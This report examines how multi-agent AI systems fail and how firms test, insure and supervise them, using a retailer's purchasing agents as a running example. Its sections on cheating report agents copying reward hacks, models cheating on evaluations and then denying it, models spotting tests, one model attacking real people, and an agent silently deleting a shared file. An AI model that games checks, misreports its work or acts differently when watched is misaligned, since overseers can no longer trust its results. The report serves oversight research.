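The retailer could ask three forecasting agents whether the shops need more than 5,000 kettles and take the majority answer. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that two particular agents are wrong and the third is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. There are three such pairs, so exactly two agents are wrong in 2.7% of cases. All three are wrong in another 0.1%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the agents always err together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and the retailer has paid for two extra forecasts that don't improve accuracy.

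Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in public test results. They examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

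The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, not how many of those there were, so it is not a correlation between their errors. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. If they always err together, those figures rise to 10% and 6%. The statistic is 60% in both cases, but a second opinion confirms a mistake ten times as often when the models err together. To predict how well a vote would work, the retailer would also need to know how often its forecasting agents fail in the same weeks.

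*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct answers were often outvoted, and models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A simple vote also counts weak and strong models equally, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

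A model used to check another can miss mistakes that both make. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was stronger when the judge and the model it was judging came from the same company.

Agents lose more of their independence once they see each other's answers. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found that paired agents in a simulated foraging game moved towards each other's choices, though it tested only one model. The AI Village's phantom contact list is a purer case of false consensus, since the agents' agreement rested on a single empty file. To get independent opinions, an orchestrator has to collect them before the agents confer and ask where each agent got its information.

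### How cheating spreads through shared work

Agents can pick up misconduct as well as mistakes from a shared record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, registering each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task in a way its setter did not intend. Every agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

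When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents cheated before there was anything to copy, and Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated, but only 4 of 68 did without the sentence.

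Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that they can learn a working method from any cheat in the record. The second explanation fits better, since agents copied rejected cheats too. Deleting rejected work from the record might therefore help, but Vaid did not test that.

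In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each job therefore looks like an easy precaution, though it loses some context.

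Warnings worked if they came before the system accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the system had marked as accepted. Vaid recommends that a system run hidden tests before it marks anything as accepted. Somebody has to write those tests and keep them from the agents, which is easier for code than for forecasts.

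These effects may be larger or smaller in other work. About 16,000 of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and the faulty test could not be passed honestly, whereas most real tasks can be completed honestly. Behaviour also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a buyer can't assume a model will behave well because of its brand.

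### Mixed models and a check before acting

Some of the evidence favours combining models from different companies. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 24% of tasks when a correction came from its own family of models, but in 3.3% when the correction came from another family. Mixing models can also save money. On the general reasoning questions, Barrak's best mixed chains reached 92.4% accuracy, against 93.5% for an all-Gemini chain that cost considerably more. However, the retailer would have to manage several vendors, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that strong models from different companies will still share many of their mistakes.

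The timing of a check matters at least as much as who does it. In Mao and colleagues' tests with all four sub-agents, the risk kept spreading in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action, and in 56.5% when it arrived after. Once a dangerous action was complete, the system undid the harm in only 3.9% of cases. Forcing a check before any change improved six of eight measures under two harnesses, but under one of them it raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. Under the third harness, six of the eight measures got worse. That harness seldom passed a safer answer back to the orchestrator, so the check rarely had one to use.

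A final check against the original request can catch a different kind of error, in which each agent follows the previous agent's message faithfully but the job drifts away from what the user wanted. Running this check once takes little work, but relying on it alone is wasteful. In the 20-step job, suppose the retailer checks only at the end, catches 80% of the failed runs and starts again each time it catches one. It would need about two full runs per job on average, and 74% of the results it accepted would be right, compared with 82% for checks at every step.

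The check also needs something definite to compare the order with. If the head of purchasing had asked for 1,000 kettles, even simple software could have flagged an order for 10,000. But she only told the orchestrator to keep the shops in stock, and an order for 10,000 also meets that instruction. A useful check would have to compare the order with past sales, using figures from the shops' tills because the forecasting agent may be the source of the error.

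## Testing, outside assessment and insurance

Before the retailer lets its agents spend money, it can test them on simulated orders to see how often they make errors and whether safeguards such as the spending limit catch those errors. The supplier, a regulator or an insurer may also want to see this evidence, but the retailer has an interest in making the results look good.

### Tests of a single agent

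The best-known public tests measure what agents can do. SWE-bench gives them real software faults to fix, and WebArena gives them tasks on realistic websites. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores do not by themselves measure how well an agent resists an attacker or sticks to its user's aims over a long job. Other tests do cover attacks. In one that the paper cites, researchers hid instructions in material that agents had to read, and an agent built on GPT-4 followed them in about one case in four. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the retailer could still test the purchasing agent this way, by planting a message from a dishonest supplier among its emails.

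Most test results are averages, but a buyer may need to know how often an agent completes a series of tasks without a mistake. If the purchasing agent gets 90% of orders right and its attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight in a row right. At 99% per order, the chance is 92%. With eight orders a week, it would make a mistake in most weeks at 90% accuracy and in about one week out of 13 at 99%.

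*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measured how often AI models answer correctly on a single try and how consistently they do so. The exam has 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

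Even so, 86% is higher than it would be if the errors were independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong every time, and half to questions that it got right only on some tries. The retailer can find the first kind of failure with a single test and keep such jobs away from the agent, but it needs repeated runs to find the second.

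The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. More than half of the questions include a picture, and visual mistakes account for 73% of the wrong answers. People answered 91% of a sample of the questions correctly, but no one tried a question more than once, so the exam didn't measure human consistency. It tests models rather than agents, because the models had no tools and gave a single reply.

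A short record with no failures can also mislead. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the retailer needs about 300 runs without a failure, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. Those runs also have to resemble the real work, including the Christmas rush.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can score well on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In cyber tests with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Newer models have since replaced both. When asked afterwards, most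 of the models tested would not admit to any wrongdoing.

Counting how often agents cheat on tests is difficult. NIST searched old test transcripts with a review tool and had people confirm the cases it found, but warns that the tool may have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This method could still miss cheating that uses a loophole nobody planted.

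In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on AI models. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's cheating rate is its average over 25 scenarios, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

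| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Three of these models come from Google, and their rates range from 8% to 63%, so a buyer has to look up the exact model and not just the company. The average can also hide a high rate in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If that one scenario resembled the retailer's stock system, the average would greatly understate the retailer's risk.

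### Why good agents can make a bad system

Agents can each pass their own tests and still produce a fault when they work together. In the carton mix-up, each agent handles the order correctly in its own company's units, so neither company would find the fault by testing only its own agent.

Other faults take time to develop. For example, the forecasting agent might treat last week's order as a measure of demand, while the purchasing agent adds 10% to each forecast in case of a rush. Both habits look sensible in a single trial, but because each order feeds the next forecast, ten weeks of this would raise an order of 1,000 kettles to 2,594. Agents can also behave differently in a group. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after they saw a teammate get away with it, so an agent's low cheating rate when tested alone may not hold in a team.

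Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents together, in the configuration the company will use, over many rounds. The company should start in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, and add more as its confidence in the controls grows. It should also introduce faults deliberately. For example, the retailer could withhold a forecast, send a quantity with no unit, or delay the supplier's confirmation by an hour. A good system would wait or ask for help, while a poor one might assume that the delayed order had failed and place it again.

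These tests require many runs. If each of four agents can be in any of ten states, the system has 10,000 combinations, and with eight agents it has 100 million. Each combination also needs more than one run, because the same starting point can lead to different results. The retailer also can't put the supplier's agent into its own test environment unless the supplier agrees. Reid and colleagues say that existing methods rely on simplified simulations, which leave a wide gap between what companies test and what happens in use. Companies often have a language model grade the runs, but it may make the same mistakes as the agents it is grading.

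A system can also be safer than the model inside it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would carry out unauthorised attacks in scenarios simulated entirely by other language models. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. The result is a warning about the model, but it does not show how often an attack would get past the filters.

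### When a model suspects a test

The main objection to this testing is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts. The two figures come from different tests, so they cannot show how fast this behavior is becoming more common. A model may also consider the possibility without acting on it.

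Good behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

Bad behaviour in a test can still count as evidence when the model suspects that the test isn't real. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would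 harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is persuasive, but it doesn't make good test results reliable, because a model that passes a test it has recognised may still fail outside it.

Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data and unrealistic replies from tools can reveal a test. The retailer has an advantage over a model's developer because it can run the test within its own business. For a few months, it could give the agents live sales figures, let them draft orders alongside its human buyers, and stop the drafts before they reach a supplier.

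The Institute for Security and Technology considers tests before release necessary, but would rely less on them and more on gradual release, live data and repeated decisions about whether to keep a system running. The retailer might start with one shop and a limit of £1,000 per order. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI likewise monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents look for misbehaviour. But evidence from real use arrives only after the system has had a chance to do harm, so the early stages have to be ones in which a failure would do little harm.

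Some safeguards work the same way whether or not the agent suspects a test. For example, the checkpoint that rejects orders above £25,000 is ordinary software, so it rejects them in either case.

### The written safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. The author starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

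The retailer might claim that its agents cannot commit more than £25,000 to unwanted stock in any week. To support this, it would have to show that the checkpoint rejects every order above the limit, that a shared running total covers all of the purchasing agents, and that no agent can raise its own limit. The evidence could include tests with oversized and forged orders. Setting out the argument this way helps a critic find its weak point. The critic would ask what happens if the supplier reads 1,000 kettles as 1,000 cartons, and the retailer would have to add a claim about the supplier's checks or withdraw its overall claim.

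Syed and colleagues propose a broader framework with six phases, from specification to monitoring. In each phase, a company collects required evidence and decides whether to continue, with stricter requirements where failure would do more damage. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the framework works.

A case is easiest to write for a narrow job. Reid and colleagues explain that conventional risk assessment requires a complete list of a system's activities, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. As a result, many agents never get beyond the experimental stage, and companies restrict others until they fit the conventional assessment. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company could approve each of an agent's plans instead of the agent as a whole, or give the agent more freedom as it builds a good record, as it would with an apprentice. However, a company can hold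 an apprentice responsible for bad work, which it can't do with an agent.

### Outside assessors

An AI company that assesses its own model wants the model to pass, just as the retailer wants its safety case to succeed. Two leading developers have therefore brought in outside assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

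METR appears to have broader access at Anthropic than OpenAI's four assessors have at OpenAI, since each of the four works within an agreed scope. But four organisations with different methods may notice things that one would miss. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Because the industry replaces its models every few weeks, a delayed report may describe a model that customers no longer use. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

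Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Bank examiners represent a public authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement. An assessor may also be less independent if it depends on fees from the company it examines, because it could lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. Credit-rating agencies faced this criticism after the 2008 financial crisis because they were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated.

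These arrangements give the retailer evidence about the model and the company that made it, but not about the system the retailer has built. An assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI, for example, has no reason to check whether a shop and its supplier count kettles in the same units.

### What a certificate covers

Few customers have time to read an assessor's report, so a certificate shows only that the assessor gave a pass. The certificate's usefulness depends on what the auditor examined. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. A retailer could meet this standard and still have a purchasing agent that misreads orders. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, which applies to agents themselves and which the company combines with insurance.

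Agents also change more often than most certified products. If the retailer's vendor replaces the model on Monday, a certificate from the previous Friday describes a different agent. A useful certificate would name the model version, tools and spending limits that the auditor tested, and lapse when any of them changed. Even then, it would cover only the retailer's side unless the auditor had also tested the connection with the supplier.

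### Insurance

Insurance can ensure that money is available when an agent fails, though it does not make the agent more trustworthy. It may also improve behaviour, because an insurer can refuse cover or charge more unless the customer sets spending limits and keeps proper logs.

The retailer's liability insurance pays for harm to other people, so it could cover a delivery driver injured by a pallet of surplus kettles. It would not normally pay for the 9,000 kettles the retailer ordered by mistake. Even the driver's claim may be uncertain if the policy excludes AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses from January 2026 that exclude certain generative AI claims from general liability policies. These clauses are optional, so the retailer has to check whether its own policy includes them.

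Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This makes testing part of the contract, because the parties need a measure of normal performance to tell whether the tool has fallen short. An average score may be a poor measure, because the purchasing agent could keep its 99% success rate while its rare mistakes grew from orders of ten surplus kettles to orders of 9,000.

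To set a price, an insurer multiplies the chance of a claim by its likely size, then adds its costs and a margin for uncertainty. The surplus kettles cost £180,000, so the expected annual loss is £180 if the chance of such an order is one in 1,000 a year, but £3,600 if it is one in 50. Past claims would normally narrow the range, but Reid and colleagues report that real-world data on agent failures remain scarce. Public databases record harm only once it becomes known, and companies have little reason to publicise failures they catch internally. Data on these near misses would be particularly useful to an insurer because near misses are likely to be more common than large losses.

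The insurer also has to consider whether its customers will fail together. Suppose it covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance a year of a £180,000 loss. If the failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, costing £1.8 million. If instead all 1,000 use the same model and a faulty update affects them all once in a hundred years, the average annual cost is still £1.8 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 of those years and £180 million in the remaining one. It could limit this risk by capping its total payout for any one model or by insuring retailers that use different models, though models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes.

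## Human supervision while agents are running

Even thorough testing will miss some bad orders that appear only in live use, but a person may still be able to stop them. Suppose the retailer now runs 50 agents, each taking 20 consequential actions an hour, such as placing an order, changing a price or issuing a refund. Its staff then have to supervise 1,000 actions an hour. They can approve actions in advance, check a sample afterwards or respond to alerts from an automated monitor. The retailer can also set limits that apply even when nobody is watching, and give someone the power to stop the agents.

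### Five forms of supervision

When a purchasing agent needs approval for an order, it pauses and shows the order to a human buyer. She can accept it, reject it or correct the quantity before the supplier sees it, so she has nothing to undo. She is more likely to notice a problem if the request shows the 10,000 kettles to be ordered beside last December's sales of 950 than if it gives only a product code and a total. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends short requests that make the risk clear. In complicated cases, the reviewer could edit the agent's plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

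A reviewer who samples finished work does not hold up the agents, so she can take longer over each case. She decides whether the agent did the job properly and whether to change its instructions or permissions. She can cancel an agent's order before the supplier ships it, but after that she has to negotiate a return.

A supervisor needs to see how an agent reached its result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary lab tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the group, and its answer was close enough to pass because that fly happened to move at nearly the average speed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

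An automated monitor can check all 1,000 actions and send a person only the suspicious ones. The monitor may be a simple rule, such as flagging any order above twice last year's sales, or another language model. The person sees the alert and any accompanying evidence, and decides whether to step in. If the monitor holds the action until she replies, she can still prevent it. Otherwise the agent carries on, and she can reverse only what has not yet become final. She never sees the bad orders that the monitor misses. IMDA also suggests refusing an action by default when supervisors are unreachable, so that an unanswered request at 3 am does not count as permission.

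The purchasing agent's £25,000 limit works without anyone supervising the agent. The head of purchasing makes her decision when she sets the limit, and afterwards she may see only a list of refused orders. She never has to undo a blocked order, though she may have to place it herself if it was a good one. A sandbox is a stricter limit, a closed environment that keeps an agent away from other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure every new capability.

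A stop order halts one agent or all of them, but it does not reverse anything they have already done. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping models on the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It was built to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. At 1,000 actions an hour, the retailer's agents would take about ten more actions in those 35 seconds, and they could take far more before anyone noticed the problem and decided to intervene. The system covers OpenAI's own research work, so the retailer would need its own.

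Somebody also has to know that stopping an agent is their job. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists at companies expanding their use of agents. The specialists feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear owner to stop them, and one asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken effect.

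### How much a reviewer can examine

If agents take 1,000 actions an hour, a reviewer who needs two minutes for each can examine 30 of them, or 3%. Examining all of them would take 34 reviewers working without a break. If every action had to wait for a single reviewer, the queue would grow by 970 an hour. After eight hours, 7,760 actions would be waiting, and the reviewer would need about 259 hours to clear them.

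The two minutes that the retailer's reviewer spends on each decision may also be too little when several agents have worked on it. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

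When agents take more actions than a person can review, the usual answer is to rank the actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Suppose a reviewer has an hour, each check takes two minutes, and 20 of 1,000 actions either commit more than £20,000 or cannot be undone. The reviewer can check all 20 in 40 minutes and spend the remaining time on ten actions picked at random from the other 980. Some evidence suggests that irreversible actions are rare enough for this approach to work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers almost a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the sample included trivial steps, and Anthropic's own model classified the actions.

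With this ranking, nobody looks at 970 actions an hour. If 0.5% of the low-risk actions are wrong, the agents make about 39 such mistakes in an eight-hour day. The reviewer checks 80 low-risk actions in that time and has about a one in three chance of finding at least one mistake. Over several weeks, her sample would give the retailer a fair estimate of the error rate, but it would prevent very few errors.

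The ranking can also put an action in the wrong group. An order for 1,000 kettles costs £20,000, so it counts as low-risk even if the supplier is about to read it as 1,000 cartons. A hundred mistaken refunds of £30 each look harmless one at a time. An order that the retailer can cancel at noon may be irreversible once the lorry leaves at 4 pm, so the reviewer has to see it before then.

There may also be too many high-risk actions for the reviewer to check. If the number doubled before Christmas to 40 an hour, she could not check them all, let alone sample the other actions. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer in advance. If the agents exceed it, the company should slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

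### What people do with approval requests

These calculations assume that the reviewer pays full attention to each request. Anthropic calls the loss of that attention "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests to take an action. Most of those actions may simply have been safe, but users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they do object when a request gives them something substantial to judge.

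Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not what Anthropic was measuring. They rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked it in 937 (89%). Using both would have stopped it in 943 cases, six more than the automated check alone.

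Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. At two minutes per request, the retailer's reviewer would reach her fiftieth in under two hours.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check, rather than manual approval, the default for many customers. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a buyer who is responsible for a budget. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Outside testers have also found gaps in automated monitoring.

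Many users had already reduced the number of requests themselves. Anthropic's earlier study, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

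Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but users also have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that does not stop for approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures do not measure how often users stopped something dangerous.

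Anthropic also found that people supervised agents less on harder tasks. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but an agent also has more chances to make mistakes on a complex task.

### Mistakes in work that looks finished

People can see a dangerous command in the request, but they may miss mistakes in work that appears complete. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases (39%), even though the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

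Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the mistake, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the mistake and 5.8 when they missed it. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the retailer, this suggests choosing a reviewer who knows how kettles sell over one who has mainly used agents.

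Visible failures made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

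The participants were aged 19 to 35 and worked on short exercises, so professional reviewers may do better. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and that research in real workplaces is only beginning.

### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

A break relieves a supervisor's tiredness but may not restore lost skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents take over a task, the people supervising them practise it less and become worse at spotting errors, a problem psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 for earlier automation. Approvals from inattentive supervisors are also a poor measure of the quality of the work. If a developer trains its next model on them,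 the model may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to approve.

This position paper has no experiment of its own and relies on studies of other automated systems and chatbots, along with early reports from programmers. It makes the decline plausible but does not measure it in people who supervise agents for years. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two works are not fully independent.

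One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. Following a plan while an agent carries it out is harder than reading a document. They also doubt that better explanations from agents would be enough, because an explanation can be wrong or make people trust a bad decision.

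The retailer could easily try some of their remedies. The buyer could write down how many kettles she expects to need before she sees the agent's order. If she writes 1,000, an order for 10,000 will stand out. She could also plan some orders without the agents to keep her skills up, and take turns reviewing requests with colleagues so that nobody does it all day. The retailer could put deliberate mistakes among the requests and count how many she catches.

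Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people work to satisfy it. For example, a buyer with a target for rejections could meet it by turning down good orders. Activity is also a poor measure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed the hidden mistake spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so a manager who counted keystrokes would have rated the more successful reviewers as less busy.

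### What official guidance asks for

Under Singapore's framework, organisations should decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. IMDA lists high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice the median distance. Users can add their own checkpoints, for example for purchases above a certain amount. For high-risk actions, an organisation can also require reviewers to justify their decisions in writing.

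One of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. It can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. Users can permanently approve some commands, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a command looks suspicious. The retailer could similarly let an agent read sales figures without approval, give it permission to change prices for one day at a time, and require new approval for any order that looks unusual.

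IMDA also advises organisations to divide responsibility among the leaders who set the permitted uses, the product teams who build and monitor the agents, the security teams and the users. Reid and colleagues go further and recommend linking each agent to a named person who oversees its settings and behaviour, though their report does not commit the Australian government to any policy. Passi and Singh add that whoever supervises an agent needs enough time, training and authority, because otherwise they may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

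The two documents suggest different ways to check whether supervision works. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could mean that the agent performs well or that the reviewer approves everything. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors, so that approving one is clearly a reviewer's mistake. They also suggest comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time.

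Companies appear to want automated controls as well as human ones. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 executives, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of records that trace an agent's actions. 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions "highly critical", but this figure excludes those who chose "critical", so it can't be directly compared with the other two. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells tools for governing AI.

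### The case for fewer approvals

Approvals cost money and delay work, and an agent that stops for permission at midnight may do nothing until morning. According to Anthropic, business customers who use its automated check complete about 25% more code changes. These customers chose to use it, so they may already have been more productive.

Replacing manual approvals with an automated check does not necessarily increase harm. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because a model graded the harm and people who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work.

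In Anthropic's system, the agent goes back to asking a person for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

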